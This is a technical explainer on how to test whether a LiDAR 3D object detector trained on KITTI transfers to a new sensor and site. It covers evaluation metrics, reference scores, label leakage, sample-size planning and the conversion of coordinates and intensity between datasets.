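# Testing whether a LiDAR 3D object detector trained on a benchmark works with a new sensor at a new site

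## LiDAR detectors, driving benchmarks and what a new site changes

A LiDAR 3D object detector is a neural network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in laser scans, usually taken from the roof of a vehicle, and draws a three-dimensional box around each. Automated vehicles use these detectors to work out where other road users are and how much room they take up. The network learns from scans in which people have already drawn the boxes. Collecting and labelling scans is expensive, so many teams start from a public dataset. One of the first, and still among the most used, is KITTI, recorded in 2011 from a Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany.

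Suppose a team trains a detector on KITTI and then uses it on another vehicle in Phoenix, Arizona, where the cars are longer, the scanner is a different model mounted at a different height, and the annotators follow different labelling rules. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment, with the dataset of the robotaxi company Waymo as the new site. The detector trained on KITTI scored about 12 out of 100 on cars in Waymo's data, while the same design trained on Waymo's data scored about 68. In this experiment, KITTI is the source and Waymo is the target. Running the detector on the target without retraining is called direct transfer, and the accuracy lost because the source and target differ is called the domain gap.

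### From laser pulses to a point cloud

A spinning LiDAR carries a vertical stack of laser channels, called beams, each tilted up or down at a fixed angle. While the stack turns, every beam fires pulses in quick succession and the sensor times the echoes. Half the echo time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range r. With the beam's inclination φ and the rotation angle θ at the moment of firing, the point that reflected the pulse lies at

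x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ.

The points from one full turn make up a scan, or point cloud. Most sensors add a fourth number to each point, the intensity or reflectance. It measures the strength of the returning pulse, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is.

KITTI's scanner, a Velodyne HDL-64E, has 64 beams spread over a vertical field of view of 26.8° and turns ten times a second. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues), the paper that documents the dataset, reports about 120,000 points per scan. The scanner used for nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, has 32 beams spread over 40°. *Semi-Supervised Diversity-Aware Domain Adaptation for 3D Object detection* (Winter, Wawrzyński and colleagues, 2025) gives the vertical angle between neighbouring beams as 0.4° for KITTI and 1.33° for nuScenes. At 30 m, the beams are therefore 21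 cm and 70 cm apart, so about seven beams from the KITTI scanner hit a car 1.5 m high, compared with about two from the nuScenes scanner.

The horizontal step, the angle between two successive pulses of one beam, depends on the scanner's rotation speed as well as its model. ParisLuco3D, a dataset from Paris, uses the same scanner as nuScenes, but spinning at 10 turns a second instead of 20. This halves the step from 0.32° to 0.16° and doubles the points per scan from 34,000 to 68,000. A published step is worth recomputing before use. Geiger and colleagues give 0.09° for KITTI, but their 1.3 million points a second, divided among 64 beams and 10 turns a second, come to about 2,000 pulses per beam per turn, or a step of 0.18°. The smaller figure is probably the sensor's finest step, reached at a slower spin.

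*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the Waymo dataset, defines a 3D box with seven numbers: three coordinates for the centre, the length, width and height, and a heading angle. The box has no pitch or roll. KITTI makes the same assumption, which would be less accurate on a steep ramp.

### One scan through a detector

*GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) uses Voxel R-CNN, a typical modern design. The software crops the point cloud to 75.2 m on every side and to heights between −2 m and 4 m, then divides this space into voxels, small cells of 10 × 10 × 15 cm. This gives about 90 million cells for a scan of perhaps 160,000 points, so nearly all the cells are empty and the network computes only on the rest. In the simplest scheme, the network receives the average of the points in each occupied voxel. *PointPillars*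 (Lang, 2019) introduced a variant that needs less computation, in which each cell is a pillar spanning the full height. A small network encodes the points in each pillar, and the result is a flat picture from above that an ordinary image network can process.

Layers of filters then combine each cell with its neighbours to produce features, which are lists of numbers that describe the local shape. These layers also shrink the grid, by a factor of eight in most of the designs compared in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The network then flattens the grid into a bird's-eye-view map. With the settings above, the map has 188 × 188 cells, each 80 cm wide.

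The detection head proposes boxes at every cell of this map. Many heads start from anchors, preset boxes that usually come in two orientations per object class, which here makes about 70,000 anchors for cars alone. For each anchor, the network outputs a score, its confidence that a car is there, and corrections that shift, resize and rotate the anchor to fit. Developers usually set the anchor close to the mean object size in the training data, so the average size of a Karlsruhe car is built into the detector before training begins. Anchor-free heads, such as CenterPoint's, predict a centre and a size directly, but they also learn plausible sizes from the training scans.

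A one-stage detector stops there. A two-stage detector takes the best proposals, gathers the features inside each, and corrects the box and score again. Both kinds tend to produce several boxes for the same car. The last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

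Some detectors work on raw points instead of a grid. *PointRCNN* (Shi, 2019) sorts the points into foreground and background, proposes boxes from the foreground points, and refines each box in its own coordinate frame. Mixed designs such as PV-RCNN use voxels to propose boxes and point features to refine them. Of the nine detectors that Eskandar and colleagues tested, one was point-based, four used voxels or pillars, and four were mixed. None of these designs makes a detector independent of the scanner. PointRCNN resamples every scan to the same number of points, and a voxel grid evens out some of the variation in density, but Wang and colleagues note that both steps only reduce the differences between point clouds.

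### How the score comes about

A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a true box is high enough. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume of their union. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012) requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

The 0.7 IoU threshold for cars is strict enough to reject a correctly located box because its size is wrong. Winter and colleagues give the average car box as 4.40 × 1.79 × 1.49 m in KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, and 5.15 × 1.93 × 1.71 m in Waymo, recorded in the United States. If the two boxes share a centre and heading, their IoU is 11.7 m³ over 17.0 m³, or 0.69. A detector that located an average Waymo car perfectly but gave it the average KITTI dimensions would therefore get no credit. In the bird's-eye view, which ignores height, the same boxes have an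 IoU of 0.79 and pass. Most transfer studies therefore report both a full 3D score and a bird's-eye-view score.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Both depend on how low a score one accepts. Average precision (AP) summarises the whole range. Take a scan with four real cars and a detector that returns five boxes, listed here from the highest score down, with precision and recall recomputed after each:

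| Box | Score | Best IoU with a real car | Correct at 0.7 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.84 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.00 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the average, over all levels of recall, of the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or above. Here the highest precision is 1.00 for recall up to 0.50 and 0.75 for recall from 0.50 to 0.75. Beyond that it counts as zero, because the detector never finds the fourth car. So AP = 100 × (0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75) = 68.8.

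If box 2 is a little too short and its IoU drops from 0.72 to 0.69, it becomes a false detection and its car becomes a missed one. Precision after box 4 falls to 0.50 at a recall of 0.50, and AP falls to 37.5. Shortening one box by a few centimetres therefore lowers AP by 31 points, even though the detector still detects the same cars.

AP also depends on how many recall positions are sampled. KITTI originally used 11, starting at a recall of zero. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli, 2019) found that, with this sampling, a single confident, correct detection earns one eleventh of the full score, or 9.1 points, however many objects the detector misses. KITTI switched to 40 positions in October 2019, so AP figures from before and after the change are not comparable. Several of Wang and colleagues' results for distant cars are exactly 9.1, probably because of this flaw.

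The nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020), in *nuScenes*, count a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, and average AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. They chose this rule partly to separate detection from object size. The too-short box 2 would easily pass under it, so the same detector on the same scans can score well on one benchmark's AP and poorly on another's. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over object classes, so it also depends on the matching rule.

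### Five datasets, and why KITTI is narrow

KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo, ONCE and Zenseact are five public datasets that appear repeatedly in work on transfer. *SPOT* (2023) and *AD-PT* (2023) describe ONCE, and Zenseact comes from the *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) paper. Angles and beams refer to the main roof sensor, and the point counts come from Winter and colleagues.

| Dataset | Place | Beams | Vertical field of view | Points per scan | Labelled area | Weather and light |
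|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe and surroundings | 64 | −23.6° to +3.2° | 120,000 | Front camera's view, about 90° | Clear, daytime |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 32 | −30° to +10° | 34,000 | 360° | Clear, cloud, rain; day and night |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 64, plus four short-range LiDARs | −17.6° to +2.4° | 177,000 | 360°, to 75 m | Clear, cloud, rain; day, dawn and night |
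| ONCE | Several Chinese cities | 40 | −25° to +15° | 70,000 | 360°, in about 15,000 of a million scans | Clear, cloud, rain; various times of day |
| Zenseact | 14 European countries | 128, plus two 16-beam LiDARs | 40° | 254,000 | Front camera's view, 120°, to 245 m | Clear, cloud, rain, snow; varied light |

Published sensor figures do not always agree. Wang and colleagues say the nuScenes beams run from −16° to +11°, while the dataset's makers give −30° to +10°. A tester who needs exact angles should measure them in the point clouds.

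KITTI is by far the narrowest of the five benchmarks. Geiger and colleagues recorded it on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011, all in daylight, with one scanner 1.73 m above the road. They planned to add night, tunnels, fog and rain later. The scanner covers 360 degrees, but the annotators labelled only what the front camera could see, so KITTI has no labelled examples of cars beside or behind the vehicle. The object benchmark has 7,481 labelled training scans, which researchers usually split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. Eskandar and colleagues count about 14,000 cars but only 734 cyclists in the training data. For comparison, *STELLAR* (2026) reports 3D detectors trained on more than 50 million driving examples.

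People still use KITTI because its few thousand scans are quick to train on and almost every well-known detector has a KITTI score to compare with. Researchers also apply its conventions to other datasets. Malić and colleagues used KITTI's metrics in all their experiments on four datasets, and Winter and colleagues, writing in December 2025, converted nuScenes and Waymo into KITTI's format before testing. But KITTI scores no longer separate good detectors from better ones well. On the leaderboard for boxes in the camera image, the first entry for cars scores 98.06 and the hundredth scores 94.77. A one-point gain at that level is weak evidence that a detector is better in Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, and even weaker evidence that it is better in another city such as Phoenix.

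### What changes at a new site

The objects, the way the sensor samples them, the viewpoint and the labels all change between Karlsruhe and Phoenix. A single score on the target data combines the effects of all four changes.

The clearest difference in objects between sites is the length of cars. The best-selling car in Germany in 2023 was the Volkswagen Golf, which is 4.26 m long, and in the United States it was the Ford F-series, at 5.89 m. Length matters because a LiDAR receives echoes only from the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to use what it learned from the cars in its training data to estimate where the far end is. Traffic in parts of Asia also includes more scooters, motorcycles and rickshaws, and a detector trained in Karlsruhe may have no class for them.

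Sampling covers everything that determines which points come back from an object: the number and spacing of the beams, the horizontal step, the scan pattern and the wavelength. A solid-state LiDAR, which has no spinning stack, produces a pattern of points on a car that is very different from any in KITTI. Rain, fog and snow also affect sampling, since they weaken the echoes and add false ones. Winter and colleagues note that a team can imitate a sparser sensor by deleting beams from its training scans, but that going from a sparse sensor to a dense one is harder. Intensity values transfer so badly that researchers who train detectors for unseen sites commonly leave them out.

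Viewpoint is the height, position and tilt of the sensor on the vehicle. In KITTI, the road surface lies 1.73 m below the scanner, and a detector that takes raw coordinates as input learns that offset along with the shapes of cars. On a van with the scanner at 2.5 m, the road lies at −2.5 m. If the team keeps a crop that starts at −2 m, it removes the road and the lowest half metre of every car before the network runs. Malić and colleagues note that researchers commonly shift one dataset vertically to align it with the other. This corrects the height but does not change the angle at which the beams strike each object.

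Unlike the other three, a change in labels can lower the score even when the street, the sensor and the detector's output stay the same. Waymo's annotators include the side mirrors in a car's box, while nuScenes annotators leave them out. A box that fits a car tightly under the nuScenes rule is too narrow under Waymo's, and the mirrors alone can account for much of the error that an IoU threshold of 0.7 allows.

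## Planning the test: references, data and sample size

A target score means little without a reference score, such as that of the same design trained on target data. The KITTI-trained detector of Wang and colleagues reached a 3D AP for cars of 8.3 on nuScenes and 12 on Waymo. The same design scored 21.2 on nuScenes when trained on nuScenes, and 68 on Waymo when trained on Waymo. Training on KITTI instead therefore lowered the score by 13 points on nuScenes and 56 on Waymo, even though the two KITTI-trained scores were similar. All these scores are for "moderate" difficulty, which in this experiment includes cars within 70 m and excludes the more heavily hidden ones.

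### Three scores to collect first

The tester needs the detector's score on source data, its direct-transfer score on target data, and the in-domain reference score, all for the same detector design, object class and metric.

The source score shows whether the training worked. It was 68.9 on KITTI here, and a team whose own run scores far below the published figure has a fault to find before testing on the target data. The source score does not predict the target score. In *ParisLuco3D*, Sanchez, Soum-Fontez and colleagues (2023) trained seven detectors on nuScenes and tested them on their Paris scans. DSVT, a transformer design, had the highest mAP on nuScenes (44.2) and the lowest in Paris (9.1). PV-RCNN was second from last on nuScenes (29.6) and first in Paris (17.3).

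With all three scores, the tester can split the apparent loss into two parts. The detector trained on KITTI scores 68.9 on KITTI but 8.3 on nuScenes, a loss of 60.6 points. A detector trained on nuScenes scores 21.2 there, which is 47.7 points below the KITTI figure, probably because nuScenes scans are much sparser. Only the remaining 12.9 points come from training on the wrong dataset, and adaptation might recover these.

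Detectors trained elsewhere sometimes beat the in-domain reference, although many papers call it an "oracle" and treat it as an upper bound. *ST3D++* (2021) reports that detectors adapted with its method outscored the reference on KITTI's pedestrians. Eskandar and colleagues found that detectors trained on Waymo's clear-weather scans did at least as well on rainy scans from Kirkland as detectors trained on Kirkland, with the clearest difference for pedestrians. The size of the training sets may be part of the reason. Kirkland has about 21,000 labelled training pedestrians and Waymo has 2.2 million, of which the experiment used a fifth.

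More training data can also raise the reference's score. Wang and colleagues trained their Waymo reference on 12,000 scans and their KITTI detector on 3,712, so some of the 56-point gap may come from the extra scans. A tester can check this by training a second reference on a random subset of the target data that is the same size as the source training set.

Most new sites have no labelled training set, and the team can barely afford test labels. The best substitute is a small labelled set for fine-tuning the source detector. *MS3D* (2023) uses a source detector fine-tuned on target labels as its reference, and fine-tuning needs far fewer scans than training from scratch. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, detectors trained on Waymo or on Lyft's Californian dataset and then fine-tuned on 20 KITTI scans roughly matched a detector trained from scratch on 500. Fine-tuning on a few dozen labelled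 scans, from drives not used in the test, therefore gives a usable reference, though probably a low one.

If even that is too expensive, a public dataset recorded with the same scanner gives a rough idea of how well a detector can do with that sensor. The match is never exact. ParisLuco3D and nuScenes use the same scanner model, for example, but in ParisLuco3D it was mounted on a van, 3.70 m above the ground. If neither option is possible, the team should report the source score and the direct transfer score and make no claim about the size of the gap. Sanchez and colleagues are in this position because ParisLuco3D has no training split, so they can rank detectors on Paris data without knowing how well one trained there would do.

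### The share of the gap closed

Once a team has adapted the detector, it has a fourth score. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, a method that retrains a detector on its own pseudo-labels, summarise the result as the share of the gap closed:

gap closed = (adapted − direct) / (reference − direct) × 100%

*STAL3D* (2024) and other later work use the same formula. Two cases from Wang and colleagues show how to interpret it. In both, they adapted the detector by resizing the cars in KITTI's scans to the target's average car size and fine-tuning it on the modified scans.

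| Transfer, cars, 3D AP | Direct | Adapted | Reference | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo, moderate | 12.3 | 49.4 | 67.9 | 37.1 / 55.6 = 67% |
| KITTI to nuScenes, hard | 8.8 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 7.0 / 11.7 = 60% |

"Hard" adds cars that are more heavily hidden. The two percentages are close, but the first detector has become moderately useful, while the second is still poor and would be poor even if adaptation closed the whole gap. This difference is visible only in the scores behind the percentages.

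The formula also gives misleading results when the reference scores close to direct transfer or below it. For cars between 30 and 50 m away on nuScenes, direct transfer from KITTI scored 4.5, the resized version 2.3 and the reference 4.1. The formula gives (2.3 − 4.5) / (4.1 − 4.5), or 550% of the gap closed, even though the adaptation almost halved the score. The share is worth computing only where the reference beats direct transfer by clearly more than the error in either score.

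A careless direct-transfer run also inflates the result. Suppose the true direct-transfer score from KITTI to Waymo had been 30, but a team got 12.3 because it forgot to align the ground heights. The team would report that the adapted detector closed 67% of the gap, when it had closed 51%.

The share of the gap closed also depends on the metric. On the transfer from Waymo to KITTI, ST3D closed 93% of the gap in bird's-eye-view AP but 75% in 3D AP. From nuScenes to KITTI, resizing the cars closed 6% of the gap in 3D AP but widened the gap in bird's-eye-view AP by 38%. Published percentages are worth recomputing from the AP scores. The main results of Yang and colleagues list 15.7% and 17.8% for ST3D combined with resizing on the transfer from Waymo to Lyft, but the AP scores beside them give 29.7% and 25.3%. The listed percentages are those for the transfer from Waymo to nuScenes, apparently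 copied into the wrong row.

### What each kind of test can isolate

The three scores measure the gap but don't explain it. Whether a team can identify a cause depends on what differs between its training and test data.

| Design | What differs | Cause it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Two public datasets | Objects, sensor, mounting, labels, often weather | None without further experiments |
| Two sensors recording the same drive | Sensor, and its exact place on the roof | The sensor as a whole |
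| One dataset, artificially thinned | Number of beams | Vertical point density |

Most papers test between two public datasets, which is inexpensive and fairly realistic. Choosing the datasets carefully removes some of the differences that make results hard to interpret. *MS3D* uses only Waymo, Lyft and nuScenes because their objects are similar in size. For the same reason, Eskandar and colleagues treat training on Waymo and testing on nuScenes as mainly a test of the sensor. It is not purely a sensor test, because the two datasets also differ in their cities and sensor mountings, and in whether a car's box includes the mirrors.

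Recording one drive with two sensors removes nearly all of that, because the streets, weather, cars and annotators are the same. Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, did this with a 64-beam and a 32-beam scanner model over 7,800 km in Europe, and tested every combination of training and test sensor. Few teams can repeat this on that scale, but a team that can borrow a scanner of the benchmark's scanner model could mount it beside the new one for a few days and run the benchmark-trained detector on both streams. Any drop in performance with the borrowed scanner comes from the site, the mounting or the labels, and any further drop with the new scanner comes from the change of sensor.

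Thinning, which removes beams from existing scans, needs no new recording. Eskandar and colleagues reduced KITTI's 64 beams to 32 and then 16, leaving the cars and their labels unchanged. At 16 beams, PV-RCNN trained on all 64 beams scored 54.1 for cars, compared with 72.7 for its reference. The 18.6-point gap can only come from the mismatch in beams. This design doesn't test the other differences of a real 16-beam scanner, such as its vertical field of view, noise and scan pattern.

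This makes thinned tests overstate how well some remedies work. When Eskandar and colleagues deleted beams at random during training, PV-RCNN gained 17.5 points on 16-beam KITTI, where the deletion exactly matches how the test data were thinned. The same method gained only 3.6 points from Waymo to nuScenes, where the scanner really changes. A thinned test is still a sensible first step, because a detector that fails it will probably also fail with a real sparse scanner, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the detector will work with one.

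### Keeping target labels out of the detector

Leakage occurs when information from the test labels reaches the detector before the test. This usually happens through small decisions that someone makes while looking at target scores, and rarely through training on the test scans.

Anchor size is one such decision, and it can change the score substantially. Eskandar and colleagues took SECOND, an anchor-based detector trained on Waymo, and ran it on KITTI with different anchors, changing one dimension at a time and keeping whichever value gave the best AP on KITTI's labels. The score for cars rose from 16.4 to 66.8 without retraining. They state that this is not domain generalisation, because they tuned the anchor on the target. The result is useful to a team that has some target labels, but it counts as adaptation. If the team uses the same labels to choose the anchor and to compute the final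 score, the score will be too high by an unknown amount.

A recall figure such as "90% of pedestrians found", unlike AP, depends on a confidence threshold, below which the system discards a box. This threshold should come from source validation data, or from target drives that the test does not use, because a tester who picks it after seeing the target's results can nearly always find one that makes the detector look good.

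The choice of checkpoint is harder to police. Training saves copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and someone has to choose which one to test. Eskandar and colleagues took the checkpoint with the best score on source validation data, and Malić and colleagues took the last one. Neither rule uses target labels, but a third rule, taking the checkpoint that scores best on the target, does. Michele, Boulch and colleagues (2024) object in *Train Till You Drop* that using target labels to decide when to stop training is widespread in work on adaptation that supposedly has no such labels. *SALUDA* (2023) makes the same complaint about using target labels to tune training settings.

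The choice of checkpoint can change the score a great deal, at least during adaptation, when the network trains on unlabelled target data and can drift. Michele and colleagues measured this for LiDAR segmentation, which assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. The last checkpoint was close to the best in most of their six transfers, but it was 38 points below the best in one, from nuScenes to a Chinese campus dataset. For object detection in camera images, *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) reports 47.8 mAP for the best checkpoint and 42.0 for the last, on a transfer from photographs to artwork. Neither result is for LiDAR object detection, so they show only that a difference of several points between two papers may come from the choice of checkpoint.

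A team can choose a good checkpoint without target labels. Michele and colleagues compare the network being trained with a simple reference model, the source network with its normalisation statistics recomputed on target data. Every 1,000 training steps, they count the points that both models classify the same way, and they stop when agreement starts to fall. In all six transfers, the checkpoint chosen this way scored within 1.6 points of the best one found using target labels. The more obvious rule of choosing the checkpoint with the most confident predictions scored 23.7 on the campus transfer, where the best checkpoint scored 61.4. The training had rewarded confidence, so confidence was no longer a good indicator of accuracy.

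In direct transfer, the team has no target data, so it must choose a checkpoint using source data alone. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) proves, for classifiers, that no rule of this kind can pick the best checkpoint for every possible target. The proof constructs two targets that share no best checkpoint, so any choice is wrong for at least one of them. Source-based rules may still work well on the targets found in practice. The team should write down its rule before anyone sees a target score, and report how much the last few checkpoints differ. If it also reports the score of the best target checkpoint, it should label that number as an upper bound.

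The surest way to protect the test is to keep its labels from the people who train the detector. Sanchez and colleagues published the ParisLuco3D scans but withheld the annotations for all but five example scans, and they limit how often anyone can submit results. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) still uses the dataset as a target that no model has trained on. A company can get most of the benefit by giving its test labels to a colleague outside the project, who scores the detector and counts the runs.

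### How many drives and objects to label

Successive scans are almost identical, so the number of boxes in a dataset is a poor measure of how much evidence it holds. ParisLuco3D has 64,000 boxes, more than three times as many as KITTI's validation set, but they all come from one 2.1 km drive. The drive lasted about twelve and a half minutes, with every tenth scan labelled, or one per second. At the van's average speed, a parked car that stays in view from 50 m ahead to 50 m behind appears in about 36 labelled scans, so a detector that misjudges it once will probably misjudge it many times.

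The team should divide its data by drive and place, never by scan, because tuning and test scans from the same street on the same day will contain the same parked cars. Test drives should cover different streets, days and times, in roughly the proportions the vehicle will meet in use.

The plan should also specify which groups will be scored separately, at least by class, range and occlusion. Wang and colleagues report results for cars at 0–30, 30–50 and 50–70 m. They use metres because KITTI's difficulty levels depend on an object's height in image pixels, which changes with the camera. Three classes, three ranges and two levels of occlusion make 18 groups, and some, such as cyclists at 60 m, may contain very few objects. It is better to choose the three or four groups that matter most for safety, collect enough objects for those, and present the other scores as rough indications.

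For recall, "enough" has a simple formula. If the expected recall is p and the team wants a 95% interval of plus or minus d, the number of independent objects is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a recall of 90%, plus or minus 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or 864 objects. A recall of 50%, which is quite possible at a badly matched site, requires 2,401 objects for the same margin. The formula fails when misses are very rare, and the tester then needs an upper bound on the miss rate.

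The 864 objects must be independent, but boxes from the same drive are correlated. This multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of boxes per drive and ρ is the correlation between two boxes in a drive. With 123 boxes per drive, a correlation of only 0.033 increases the variance about fivefold. The team then needs about 4,300 boxes, or 35 drives.

Further labels reduce the margin more if they come from new drives. If the team labels twice as many boxes in the same 35 drives, the multiplier rises to about nine and the margin shrinks only from 2.0 points to 1.9. If it spends the same effort on 35 new drives, the margin falls to 1.4. The true correlation varies with the site and the labelling interval, so a pilot of perhaps ten drives is worth doing before the team orders the rest.

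AP has no such formula, because it depends on the ranking of all the boxes together. Here the tester can resample whole drives, a form of the bootstrap:

1. From the 35 test drives, draw 35 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Pool all their scans and compute AP.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% as the ends of the interval.

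To compare two detectors, the tester scores both on the same draw each time and records the difference. Difficult drives lower both scores, so the interval for the difference is usually much narrower than the separate intervals suggest. The same draws give an interval for the share of the gap closed. A very wide interval is a sign that the reference score is too close to the direct transfer score for the share to be meaningful. Resampling single scans instead of whole drives would treat 36 views of one parked car as 36 cars and make every interval too narrow. The method is unreliable with only a handful of drives and cannot work with just one, as in ParisLuco3D.

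These intervals account for the choice of drives but not for random variation in training. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights give somewhat different detectors, and a fine-tuned reference also depends on which few scans the team labelled. Wang and colleagues averaged their ten-scan results over five rounds, and *SALUDA* trains each candidate setting from two random starts before choosing one. Three runs each for the source detector and the reference are a reasonable minimum. If the runs differ by 3 points, a 2-point gain from adaptation could be due to chance, no matter how many drives the team has labelled.

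## Making the two datasets comparable

A detector given data in the wrong format still returns boxes, so a conversion error is easy to mistake for a domain gap. Lightrun's *Evaluate on pandaset get very low precision* reposts a question from a developer who, in February 2022, ran a KITTI-trained PV-RCNN on PandaSet, a dataset from the San Francisco area, and could not explain the very low scores. The log contains several possible causes: the car anchors are fixed 1.78 m below the sensor, the network takes raw intensity as an input, and no PandaSet class maps to KITTI's "cyclist".

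### Converting scans and boxes

**Axes and heading.** In KITTI's LiDAR coordinates, x points forward and y points left. In nuScenes, x points right and y points forward, so the axes are rotated a quarter turn from KITTI's, according to the blog post *mono3d汇总* (2025). Many KITTI configurations keep only points with positive x, which lie ahead of the car. If the team forgets to correct for this rotation, the same setting keeps the points to the car's right, and a plot from above shows every detection on that side.

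Datasets and tools also have their own conventions for boxes. *KITTI Dataset for 3D Object Detection*, from the open-source 3D detection toolbox MMDetection3D, explains that KITTI's labels use the camera's coordinates rather than the LiDAR's and give the heading as a rotation about the camera's vertical axis. The position in a KITTI label is the centre of the box's bottom face, which a user asked about in *Pointpillar custom dataset annotation format* on the NVIDIA Developer Forums. MMDetection3D also changed its own definition of LiDAR boxes between versions, so anyone with older nuScenes or Lyft annotation files has to convert the sizes and headings.

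The table gives the IoU when a detector finds a 4.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 m car perfectly but the conversion contains one mistake.

| Mistake | IoU in 3D | IoU from above |
|---|---|---|
| Length and width swapped, or heading off by 90° | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom centre read as the centre of the box | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Sign of the heading reversed, car pointing straight ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign of the heading reversed, car at 30° | 0.30 | 0.30 |

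A normal bird's-eye-view score with a 3D score near zero points to a vertical error. A reversed yaw sign is harder to notice because it lowers AP only somewhat. Most cars on a straight road are parallel to the test vehicle, so their predicted boxes still match the labels, and the failures occur mostly at junctions and in angled parking bays.

**Height of the origin.** A common KITTI configuration, given in MMDetection3D's *Learn about Configs*, keeps only points from 3 m below the sensor to 1 m above it. NVIDIA's and Open3D's PointPillars settings use the same limits, as does the PandaSet question's log from OpenPCDet, another open-source toolbox. In ParisLuco3D the sensor is 3.70 m above the ground, so a car 1.5 m high extends from 3.70 m to 2.20 m below the sensor. The crop removes everything more than 3 m below the sensor, leaving only the top 0.8 m of the car, mostly windows and roof.

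The remedy is to add 3.70 − 1.73 = 1.97 m to the z coordinate of every point and label before cropping. The road then lies at −1.73 m, as in KITTI, and the car extends from −1.73 m to −0.23 m. Lowering the floor of the crop instead would bring back the missing points but leave the anchors too high. The bottom of a KITTI car anchor is at −1.78 m, which is 42 cm above the roof of the unshifted car, so the two do not overlap.

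Smaller height errors matter too. If the road height the detector learned is off by 26 cm and its boxes are off by the same amount, this error alone lowers the IoU for a 1.5 m high car to 0.7. The team should measure the height in the scans by fitting a plane to the road on several flat stretches, because tyre pressure and load can make the real height differ from the one in the drawing of the sensor mount. The fit also shows any tilt, which matters because one degree of uncorrected pitch shifts the measured road height by 87 cm at 50 m.

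**Crop limits** differ between datasets even within one toolbox. A Waymo configuration in OpenPCDet's code on GitHub keeps points at heights from −2 m to 4 m, which suits coordinates with zero height near the road, while the nuScenes configuration in a copy of OpenPCDet keeps −5 m to 3 m. A team that copies limits from one dataset to another has to check where zero height is in each.

The horizontal limits also affect the scoring. The KITTI configuration stops at 69 m ahead and 40 m to each side. The network receives no points from a labelled car beyond those limits, so it counts as missed unless the tester removes it from the test labels. On a top-down plot of missed objects, this error appears as a straight edge beyond which every labelled object was missed.

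**Intensity scale.** KITTI stores intensity from 0 to 1, and Winter and colleagues rescaled the other datasets to that range. ParisLuco3D stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Unless these are rescaled, a detector trained on KITTI would receive values up to 255 times too large and would probably do badly at every distance, in both 3D and bird's-eye-view evaluation.

Dividing intensities by 255 corrects their range, but the same value may still mean different things in the two datasets. In ParisLuco3D, ordinary surfaces have values from 0 to 100, and retroreflectors, such as number plates and road signs, have higher values. After division, the brightest ordinary surface has a value of only 0.39. A histogram of intensities from each dataset shows whether the scales agree. If they don't, retraining the source detector without intensity is the safest option. Intensity can hurt transfer even when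 both datasets use the same sensor model. When Sanchez and colleagues trained PointPillars on nuScenes, it scored 10.9 mAP in Paris without intensity and 2.5 with it.

**Number of merged scans.** One scan from a 32-beam sensor is sparse, so nuScenes detectors often merge several into one input. The configuration in the OpenPCDet copy merges ten, which raises the input from about 34,000 points to about 340,000. If a detector trained on merged scans is run on single scans, it gets about a tenth as many points as it did in training, and it misses distant objects first.

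Merging the same number of scans from each sensor is not enough if the sensors turn at different speeds. Ten nuScenes scans cover half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h leaves a trail of points about 7 m long. Ten scans from a sensor that turns ten times a second cover a full second, so the trail is about 14 m long. Merging five scans from that sensor would match the nuScenes trail, but with half as many scans. If boxes fit parked cars but are too long for moving cars or lag behind them, the merging is the likely cause.

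**Motion correction.** The test vehicle moves during a scan, so the sensor records the first and last points from different positions. At 50 km/h, with the sensor turning ten times a second, those positions are 1.4 m apart. Correction software estimates the vehicle's movement and shifts each point to where the sensor would have recorded it at a single reference time. Sanchez and colleagues publish both raw and corrected scans, but their annotators drew all the boxes on the corrected ones.

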